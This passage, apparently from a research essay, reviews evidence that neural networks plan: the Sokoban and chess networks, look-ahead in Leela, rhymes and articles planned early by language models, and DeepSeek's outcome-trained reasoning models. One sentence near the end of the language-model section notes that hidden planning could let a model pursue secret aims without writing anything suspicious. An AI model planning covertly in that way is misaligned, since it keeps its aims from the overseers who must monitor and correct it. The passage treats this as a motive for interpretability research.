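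Guez and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels. Those trained on only 1,000 did worse even on the levels they had practised. Guez and colleagues suspected this was because a larger set includes more easy levels to learn from first. That makes it harder to separate the effects of variety and difficulty, which would require comparing equally successful networks.

Memory clearly helps, but it may not be necessary. A ResNet without memory solved 96% of ordinary levels. Bush and colleagues report evidence that such a network plans too, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that its moves also depend on an internal plan. But a ResNet starts again at each move, so it can't extend a plan over several moves as the recurrent network does.

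The shape of the network's memory probably matters more than it seems to. Each square of the board has its own place in the network, next to the places for neighbouring squares, and the same weights are used everywhere, so the network has to learn only once that pushing a box to the right moves it one square. Its designers built in something close to a blank map, though not a planner. A network that runs a company would have no such map, and its actions wouldn't affect only what is nearby.

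Sokoban's rules also never change and the whole level is always visible, but even under these conditions the learned procedure has limits. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the network that handles only 10-by-10 boards, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. In simple zigzag levels, it succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much extra time it had. In the later study, making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40-by-40 level. Training had apparently taught the network a general way to build routes, but one that worked only for routes about as long as those it had practised.

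Very long training didn't turn the network's planning into pure habit, as it can with rats. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit grew slowly until about 200 million steps, then stayed about the same on hard levels and gradually shrank on medium ones. They suspect the network learned better heuristics for when to think on medium levels. It could also have come to recognise more of these levels and need less planning, which would be a small shift towards habit.

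Most replications have used networks similar to the original. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in versions with different numbers of layers and ticks, and report preliminary results from Mini PacMan, a simplified version of Pac-Man. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist of similar findings, such as plans that predict several steps ahead and routes that grow from both ends. The checklist could help researchers look for the same process in other games, but it isn't evidence that the process occurs there. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on all three studies that looked inside the Sokoban networks. If an independent group found the same process in a game without a grid, that would add more evidence than another Sokoban result.

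## Chess networks without built-in search

The Sokoban network learned from reward and had no search to copy. Strong chess programs usually have a search built in, but engineers can remove it and let a neural network pick the move by itself. This lets researchers study playing strength separately from the built-in search. A commenter had replied to Ngo's chess example that chess programs search, but that reply applies to a strong network without built-in search only if the network has learned to search internally.

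### Imitating a search engine

Stockfish, generally considered the strongest chess program, judges a move by playing out the replies to it. Suppose a knight move allows three replies, which leave the player with a 90%, 75% or 40% chance of winning. The opponent should choose the third, so the move is worth 40%. Stockfish applies this rule many moves deep and uses quick estimates for the positions where it stops.

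Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to estimate the chance of winning after a given move directly. They ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position from 10 million Lichess games. This gave them 15.3 billion examples, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. Their largest network had 270 million weights in 16 layers. Given a position and a move, it learned to predict which of 128 bands Stockfish's estimate fell into.

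A short program plays by running the network once for each legal move and picking the move with the highest estimate. The comparison between moves is therefore built in, and the network is trained only to evaluate them.

The network can't have got its good results just by memorising positions, because games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. It found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, only 1.33% of which had starting positions from the training data. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level.

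The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299, while the version of Stockfish it learned from rated 2713 on the same scale. By the standard rating formula, the network should score about 8 points in 100 games against that version of Stockfish.

Some of the network's failures came from the way the researchers set it up. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It also sometimes fails to finish games it is winning. The researchers had scored every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five get the same score. Because the network also has no record of its previous move, it can keep switching between ways to win without completing any of them. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five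 moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also rated them as winning. Even a perfect planner would have this problem if it had only those scores to go by. The network's occasional tactical mistakes are better evidence that it doesn't fully reproduce Stockfish's search.

One evaluation can replace many lines of play because the results of a search have regularities that a network can learn. For example, a knight that attacks the king and queen at once usually wins the queen, wherever they are on the board. Stockfish has to work this out each time, whereas a network can learn to recognise the arrangement, along with common exceptions such as a bishop that can take the knight. With enough of these patterns, the network's estimates will often match the result of a search that it never runs. The paper's title calls this "amortized" because Stockfish does the computationally intensive planning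 in advance and the network reuses the results. The robot that planned at night and followed a table by day did the same, but the network can also evaluate positions that Stockfish never analysed.

The network could instead have learned to run a small search using its layers. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The 2-layer network solved 54.7% of puzzles, the 8-layer network 79.5%, and the 16-layer network 81.3%. Going to 32 layers didn't help. Searching and recognising a complicated pattern both need several steps in a row, so we can't tell from this result which the network does.

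### Search-free play in 2026

Search-free networks have since become stronger and much more efficient. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 191 million weights that reaches a rating of 2374 with a single forward pass per move. The 270-million-weight network is rated 2299 on the same scale and uses more than fifty times as much computation. When the newer network instead evaluates the position after each legal move, its rating rises to 2466.

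Ratings like these depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) measures strength against Stockfish and rates the older networks from Ruoss and colleagues between 2403 and 2584, and the largest isn't the strongest. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" because the evidence comes from fast online games and matches between programs. None of these networks has a rating from slow games, in which human players have time to calculate.

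Adding search still improves play greatly. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the same network is rated 1,658 on its own and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. A single forward pass clearly doesn't replace a large search, but it could still carry out a short one.

### Looking for future moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela with its tree search removed, using only the policy network, the part of its neural network that suggests moves.

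This network was trained on games in which an earlier version of Leela searched before each move, so it did not learn from outcome reward alone. If that search explored 100 lines, of which 70 began with one move, 20 with another and 10 with a third, the policy network learned to give those moves probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The results of games influenced these numbers only indirectly, by training the estimates that guided the search. So if the network looks ahead, it may have learned to do so by imitating the search.

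The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about a future move at the square where the piece would land.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and looked for positions that simple heuristics would probably get wrong. They dropped every puzzle in which a tiny network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, and kept only those in which Leela gave each of these moves at least 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. Because the positions were selected this way, the results show what Leela can do in them but not how often it does it.

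In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the first move no longer worked. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the tiny network's. Then they ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activity at one square in one layer with activity from the changed board.

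Replacing the activity at the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it would have lowered a 50% probability for the correct first move to about 13% on average. Replacing the activity at the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%, excluding the first move's landing square and the square that had changed on the board.

Jenner and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this one link lowered the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect.

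Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. For example, 22 heads follow knight moves and 29 follow rook moves. These heads seem to help the network compute what a piece will do after it lands. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of its landing square. In 60% of cases, this reduced the probability of the first move by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%.

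Researchers also trained a probe that, given the first move's landing square, predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the 92% depended partly on what Leela had learned. But the probe could still have inferred the third move from a familiar tactic that Leela recognised without looking ahead.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

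In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether Leela compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues hadn't done. He also checked the same network for signs of later moves than they had, and found traces of the fifth and seventh. The seventh is the player's fourth move, after three replies by the opponent. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh they were only somewhat more accurate than probes on a random network.

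The results varied a lot with the kind of position. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square. When the first three moves all went to different squares, no single head mattered much. The layer-12 head was also more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in that layer was more important in lines that didn't.

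Cruz then took 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the landing square of B's follow-up move often made Leela more likely to choose A, and disrupting that of A's follow-up often made it more likely to choose B. Leela therefore represents continuations of both moves. But the network's last step converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. The network could score each line separately and compare the lines only at this last step.

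*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found that a newer Leela network handles candidate moves mostly separately. The study broke the network's activity into thousands of simpler signals and identified the 100 that most affected each candidate move. For the network's top two moves, the two sets of signals overlapped by only about 7% on average.

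One of these signals marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. In a position where White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, Lin and colleagues copied that signal to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability that the network assigned to the capture fell from 29% to 9%. We would expect this drop if the network planned ahead and foresaw the rook recapturing, but also if it had a stored rule for attacking undefended pawns next to the king.

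### How the choice changes from layer to layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. They sent the activity from each layer straight to the part of the network that outputs moves, to see which move Leela would output if it stopped after that layer.

Stopping the network after the input stage gave a rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 by layer 5 and only to 1,117 by layer 11, then jumped to 1,356 at layer 12, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network. The jump begins at the layer where Jenner and colleagues found the head that carries information back from the third move. This is consistent with look-ahead playing an important role, though other computations in those layers could also explain the jump.

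In one puzzle with a mate in two, the early layers ranked simple captures highest. Layer 9 ranked a check highest, layer 12 ranked a quiet rook move highest, and only the final output put the winning knight sacrifice first. On average, the ranking of moves in the middle layers was almost unrelated to the final ranking, so the final choice didn't gradually emerge as the strongest of a fixed set of candidates.

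Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer of Leela had the right move but the final layers replaced it. The correct moves were usually checks or captures, and Leela usually played something quieter. The early layers favor checks and captures anyway, so some of these correct answers could have been luck. But when the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests, they found much the same signs of future moves as in puzzles that Leela solved, though somewhat weaker.

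The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe moves was outweighing the result of the look-ahead. When they altered the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The network did not need to choose the safer moves to imitate the search it was trained on, because that search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move when the researchers ran it on these positions. So Leela's look-ahead can find a good move even when the network plays a different one.

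Further training on game results might correct this. Miłosz and colleagues trained a newer Leela network by having it play itself without search and learn from wins, draws and losses. After about two thousand training steps, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly better. Nearly all the improvement came from puzzles in which the network had already ranked the correct move second or third. It didn't recover any solution to which the original network had given less than about 5% probability. The training seems to have reordered moves the network already rated highly, without teaching it to look further ahead. But training was short, and the method penalised the network for dropping moves that the original network had rated highly, so training for longer or with a weaker penalty might do more.

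In the same study, a network trained only on puzzles improved the most at tactics, but its rating in games fell by about 260 points. Much of a network's playing strength must therefore come from abilities that puzzles don't measure, and nearly all the evidence for look-ahead comes from puzzles.

### A short search or a library of tactics

On one interpretation, Leela runs a short search, following a few promising lines in parallel and using the results to evaluate the first moves. It can't examine every line, because with about 30 legal moves per turn there are about 27,000 lines of three moves and 22 billion lines of seven. Its 15 layers also give it few steps in which to extend a line. Any internal search would have to pick out a few lines early, such as those in which checks and captures limit the opponent's replies.

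On the other reading, Leela has stored many tactical patterns, including how each tactic continues. One pattern might be a knight sacrifice that draws a pawn away and lets a rook give checkmate. The pattern would include the rook's landing square, so a probe could find that square, and disrupting it would make the pattern harder to recognise. The main results from Jenner and colleagues therefore fit both readings. Cruz says he can't definitively tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

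The heads that follow piece movements support the search reading, because they encode what a piece can do from any square and are useful in many different tactics. They are a small world model, like the weights that extend routes in the Sokoban network. Cruz found that the layer-12 head responds to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five. A library of complete tactics would have to store the two cases separately. The separate signals for different candidate moves also suggest that the network works on several lines at once.

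But a general search shouldn't depend so much on where the opponent recaptures or whether the line ends in checkmate. A search also has to take the opponent's best reply into account. Probes could read the opponent's replies from Leela's activity, but disrupting the activity on their landing squares had little direct effect in either study. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, or that removing a good reply doesn't make the player's first move any worse.

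Leela also gets some positions wrong that even a one-move search would solve. In the position with the queen capture on h7, the network gave another move a higher probability than the checkmate. When Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the checkmate rose from 29% to 92%.

Other successes look more like pattern recognition. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) includes a position where one side can draw by setting up a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. A related network found the only drawing move and correctly evaluated the position as a draw. Search programs often have trouble with fortresses because the stronger side can keep making moves without making progress. A short internal search therefore probably doesn't explain the network's success.

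Leela probably works out short lines from general knowledge of how pieces move, at least in some forcing positions, and uses learned patterns to select which lines to follow and how much weight to give them. It clearly looks ahead and represents alternatives, but the evidence that it chooses between them by their predicted results is weaker.

Cruz suggests testing such networks on positions unlike those in training, or on chess with slightly different rules. New rules would be a poor test, because even a network that searches would fail if its weights stored the normal piece movements. Legal positions with very unusual piece arrangements would be more informative. Memorized tactics should help little there, but a network that works out lines from how the pieces move should still find short forced wins.

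## Language models within a forward pass

Leela's policy network could learn from an earlier version's search. A language model learning to predict text has no search to learn from and no outcome reward, but it can still learn to prepare for words some way ahead.

### Computing now for later

The training error on a text is the sum of the errors on its tokens. When a transformer predicts a token, attention lets it use the internal activity it computed at earlier tokens. The activity at token t, written hₜ, can therefore affect the errors L on all the tokens that follow, and gradient descent adjusts it according to

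∂L/∂hₜ = ∂Lₜ₊₁/∂hₜ + ∂Lₜ₊₂/∂hₜ + ∂Lₜ₊₃/∂hₜ + …

Only the first term concerns the next token. Suppose some extra computation raises the error on the next token by 0.1, because it takes up room, but lowers the error on a word ten tokens later by 0.3. The total error falls by 0.2, so training favours the extra computation.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, a model computes something that doesn't help it predict the next token but will help with later ones. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something because it helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later as well. For example, a model that has read "Preheat the" can predict "oven" if it recognises a recipe. Recognising the recipe is a breadcrumb because it also helps the model predict "flour" two lines further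 down. If the model also worked out the baking time at that point, which has no bearing on "oven", it would be pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn pre-caching when trained on artificial data. On ordinary language, breadcrumbs explained their results better, especially in smaller models, though pre-caching mattered more as models grew. So when researchers find information about later text inside a language model, it may be there only because it helped predict the next token.

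Pre-caching isn't planning either, because in training the model learns to prepare for later text, not to cause it. But when the model generates text, it writes the later text itself, so preparing for a certain ending could influence the words that lead up to it.

### Reading the next paragraph early

Several groups have tried to measure how much of the upcoming text they can read from a model's activity. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) copied the activity of a model with 3 billion weights at a paragraph break into a fresh run with an otherwise empty prompt, then let the model continue writing. They also trained a separate decoder to turn the activity into text. On a measure of similarity to the real next paragraph, text generated from the copied activity scored 0.43 and the decoder's text scored 0.55. A model that received nothing scored 0.20, and one that received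 the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50.

The decoder got the general subject at least roughly right in 76% of cases but matched the details moderately well in only 3%, compared with 15% for copying the activity. In another model, little information about the next paragraph's topic appeared before the paragraph break. The researchers had set pairs of topics in advance, so the model may simply have been moving to the next topic in the pair.

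Stories give a model more freedom. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "Write a long story" to collect 500 stories from each of four models with 24 to 32 billion weights. They divided the stories into events and labelled each event as a change in a character's mind, in a relationship or in the world of the story. Using a model's activity at the end of one event, probes could predict the types of at least the next four events more accurately than predictions based only on how often each type occurred overall.

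Readers can often predict later events from the text so far, too. A story about two feuding sisters will probably have more quarrels, whether or not the writer has planned them. Jung and colleagues therefore built predictors that used only the text written so far, and the probes clearly beat both of the main text-only predictors only for the next event. Adding activity that the probes associated with relationship events made such events more common in one model's stories, and subtracting it made them rarer. This didn't work in another model. The researchers changed the activity at every token, so they could have affected each sentence as the model wrote it without changing any plan for the story.

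In ordinary text, the planning horizon seems to be very short. When Ma and Rui used probes to predict the eighth token ahead from the activity of three large models, the probes did no better than guesses based on token frequency.

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) suggest that these planning horizons look short partly because early plans change. On their account, a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to the model, so the model starts from its general expectations. As its own text accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and the plan settles. They asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, for lists of 60 guesses at people's heights. The models' internal activity predicted the numbers a few places ahead much better late in a list than near the start.

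That improvement may have a simpler cause. The models always output the most likely token, which tends to make lists repetitive and therefore easy to predict. Each prediction formula was also fitted to only 69 lists, with more than 3,500 activity values available as inputs, so some of the fit could be due to chance.

In another experiment, the models had to continue a series of random numbers. When the true average was 10, one model's first number averaged −1.9 after 64 real samples and 9.4 after 64 samples it had produced itself. The other model's first numbers averaged 8.5 and 10.2, a difference that could be chance. These results fit a poor first estimate that improves with context, but they don't show that either model was working towards a particular number.

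### A rhyme before its line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from a rhyming couplet. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see whether the model improvised the second line and looked for a rhyme only on reaching the last word, the researchers broke its activity down into features, simpler signals that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word and, through features that respond to comparisons, to the word "like" in the middle of the line.

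When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted a feature for "green", a word unrelated to the rhyme. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about a peaceful night became one about a green meadow.

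In the carrot couplet, inserting "green" had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break, so the feature didn't simply make the word more likely wherever it was active. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may often write a line without choosing its last word first.

### "An" before "accountant"

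Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the couplet experiment into a general test. They say that a model plans a word if it has an internal representation of that word which does two things:

- It causes the model to produce the word later than the very next token. They call this forward planning.
- It causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it. They call this backward planning.

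A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and without that representation it may fail to output "Austin" later. The next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation meets the forward condition but not the backward one.

Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses the choice between "a" and "an". A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to continue with one of the two. The right choice depends on a word the model hasn't written yet, "accountant". They prepared 458 descriptions like this, 105 of which need "an", and tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

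The two smallest models always wrote "a", which would be right in 77% of cases, so their overall accuracy would have looked quite good. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights sometimes wrote "an" when it was correct, and the 14-billion-weight model did so more than 80% of the time. A similar pattern appeared with "is" and "are". Given a sentence in which four of five dogs leave, smaller models could work out that one remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

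In the accountant example, the largest model had active features for "accountant" before it wrote the article. These fed into features that favour saying "a" or "an", which in this case favoured "an". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for planned words in cases the models had got right, the models became less likely to write "an". When they made those features five times as strong in cases the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Those models seem to have most of the mechanism, but far fewer of the features were active when they failed.

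The same changes hardly affected the cases that needed "a". A model can get these right by defaulting to "a", which is much more common than "an", and it seems to use the planned word mainly when that default would be wrong.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features favour "an" directly, simply because the two words often occur together. When they strengthened these planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but they reply that nobody would expect a model to treat "is 1 dog" that way. These are good answers, though the planned word is still only one place after the word it affects.

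### Couplets in other models

Hanna and Ameisen then tested couplets, where a model would have to plan a whole line. They used 985 opening lines. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line, and mostly improvised the rhyme near the end. There, features that respond to the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the end of the first line and carried its rhyme sound forward, which made a fitting word more likely.

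The researchers also replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet. The largest model then ended its second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, they removed the last word of the new line and asked the model to complete it, while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme than when they gave it the old line, so the earlier words in the new line had not prepared for the rhyme.

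In a small minority of couplets, however, features for a particular word, such as "night", became active just before a short phrase such as "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a sensible phrase leading up to the word. But few outputs made sense, led up to the word and also contained it. Even in the largest model, planning several tokens ahead was rare.

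The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore doesn't hold for every model that can rhyme. Ma and Rui's activation patching shows more clearly where the difference lies. They used five pairs of opening lines that differed only in their last words, such as "fright" and "fear". For each patch, they had the model complete the couplet 20 times per pair.

In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activity at the line break produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions at the most effective layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this had almost no effect at any layer, but copying the activity at the rhyme word worked well. Those two models apparently keep using the rhyme word as they write, which agrees with the late improvisation that Hanna and Ameisen found in smaller Qwen models.

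Gemma moves information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, the completion's rhyme stops depending on activity at the rhyme word and starts depending on activity at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. When they changed only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break, 57% of completions used the other rhyme.

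Five pairs of lines is a small sample, and the percentages varied a lot between pairs. The experiment also tested only whether the rhyme changed, so we can't tell from it whether Gemma had selected a particular word in advance or shaped the line to fit it.

Gemma-3-27B uses the information at the line break, but Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many weights, doesn't, so size can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has yet identified what in Gemma's design or training makes the difference. Hanna and Ameisen measured the growth in only one family of models, up to 14 billion weights. They expect planning abilities to develop piecemeal, with common and useful cases such as "an" coming before rare ones such as a whole line of verse.

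### Finding a path before writing it

Rhyming is easy to test, but a model can do fairly well at it by improvising. Finding a route is harder to improvise, because the right first step may depend on what comes several steps later.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers from scratch on such a task. Each input lists the connections between numbered points in random order, and the model has to write a path from the start to the goal. The researchers then compressed the activity on the input into one of a limited number of codes, did the same for the activity at each later step, and measured how much one code reveals about the other:

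I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

This is called mutual information. It is 1 bit if two codes each take two values equally often and always agree, and 0 if the codes are unrelated.

In models trained on an artificial grammar, the activity on the input contained a lot of information about the next few tokens, but only about a fifth as much about the token ten places later. On the path task, the amount of information about later steps stayed high. For short paths, the activity contained more information about the second point after the start than about the first, which might mean that the model was working backwards from the goal.

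Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also looked for signs that models represent alternative paths. Every puzzle had two correct paths and one decoy. For the puzzles a model solved, they compared how much information its activity carried about the unused correct path with how much it carried about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means it carried more about the unused correct path. Some of the models had been trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once instead of only the next one.

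| Trained to predict | Points in the path | Unused correct path relative to decoy | Whole path correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens | 4 | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | 6 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6 | 1.82 | 85% |

For short paths, this is decent evidence that the models computed which branches reach the goal before writing anything. But the researchers didn't change the activity to test whether the models used this information.

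Reaching 60% on longer paths may not require much planning. In the researchers' simplified example, the start connects to three points, two on correct paths and one on the decoy. A model that picked one of the three at random and made no mistakes afterwards would be right two times in three.

Next-token training may be part of the reason. In this training, the model always receives the correct preceding text, even if it would have written something else, a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the text describes a robot's route from the lobby to the library. Once the text has given the turn into the east corridor, the model can often predict the next room from a single connection between rooms, and the room after that from another. Only the first turn requires the model to work out the route all the way to the library, and an error there affects only one prediction out of many.

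According to Hanna and Ameisen, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan suggested in a 2024 paper on the pitfalls of next-token prediction that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that models do better if they learn to solve such problems backwards from the goal. That makes sense if the branches are separate, because there is then only one possible step back from each point.

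Large, well-trained models have trouble with similar problems when they must answer immediately. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, gave models a list of connections that formed either one large loop or two smaller ones, and asked whether two points were in the same loop. Without written reasoning, the models did hardly better than chance. They don't seem to have learned the repeated doubling that could in principle solve moderately large cases in one pass.

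Xu and colleagues also trained probes to read the final answer while a model was still reasoning in writing. When the model had to determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times, the probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On the loop task, the probes could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. This is good evidence, at least on these tasks, that the written reasoning doesn't merely repeat an answer the model already had. On easier questions, probes could sometimes read a rough answer early, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern-matching.

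### A planned word as a destination

The couplet experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is good evidence that the model looks ahead to two alternatives. This would be outcome-directed planning only if the model also chose between them based on their predicted results.

There is little evidence that the model predicted what line "rabbit" or "habit" would lead to before settling on "rabbit". Both words became active because they fit the sound of the first line, and "rabbit" probably gained from the mention of a carrot. Those influences alone may have led the model to settle on "rabbit".

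The experiment shows that the model can choose in advance the word its line will end on, but not how it finds the words leading there. It chose the words in between partly because they lead to "rabbit", which sounds more like choosing by outcome. But the robot with stored turns also has a destination, and it only looks up the turn that suits it. The model could likewise have learned that "like a" is a good way to lead up to an animal, and used this once it had chosen "rabbit".

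The "an accountant" example is even weaker evidence of choosing by outcome. The model has in effect already selected the noun, so it writes "an" because the article has to agree with that noun, not because of what "an" will lead to.

A better test would keep the candidate endings the same but change which ones the second line can reach. For example, researchers could require that line to have exactly three words. If the model works out lines in advance, endings that need a longer line should weaken at the line break, before it writes the second line. A learned rule about short lines might produce the same effect, so researchers would need to try many unfamiliar requirements.

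Even a model that passed this test would be planning a line of verse because someone had asked for one, as we would expect on the simulator view. Hanna and Ameisen studied hidden planning partly because it might let a model pursue secret aims without writing anything suspicious. They found little complex planning in the Qwen models. They also suggest that a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs may face more pressure to plan, because it has to continue from whatever it wrote.

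## Reasoning models and agents trained for outcomes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning on whether the final answer is right, so it comes closer than any earlier network to being trained for hard outcomes. An agent is a reasoning model in software that lets it take actions, such as running a program, and read the result of each before taking the next. Both run thousands of forward passes on one task, which gives them far more opportunity to plan than a chess network has when making one move.

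### What DeepSeek rewarded

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this training in unusual detail for a model called R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The prompt asked the model to reason before answering. The reward had two equal parts, one for a correct answer and one for marking off the reasoning from the answer. Neither scored the reasoning itself, and the developers showed the model no worked solutions at this stage.

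R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each problem. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, Aᵢ is (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one attempt is right, its Aᵢ is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more.

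A detour in a correct solution gets the same credit, here 1.73, as the step that solved the problem, much like the robot's pointless turns. But behavior that regularly accompanies success, such as checking a sum, should become more common.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer throughout training, and its developers report that it increasingly checked its work and explored other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common. In one solution, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and went back over its steps.

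The length of the responses also depended on a limit that the developers set. At step 8,200 of 10,400, they doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Evidently, longer reasoning helped, and the old limit had been keeping it too short.

DeepSeek's R1 had further training, including on examples of readable reasoning, so R1-Zero is clearer evidence of what outcome rewards do on their own.

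### Created, or made more frequent?

GRPO trains a model only on what it already writes. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, every Aᵢ is 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. So perhaps R1-Zero's base model already checked its work and changed approach at times, and training made both more frequent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the model has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving the problem at least once. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems 2% of the time. With 256 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving each.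 If training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to 0 on the second, its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

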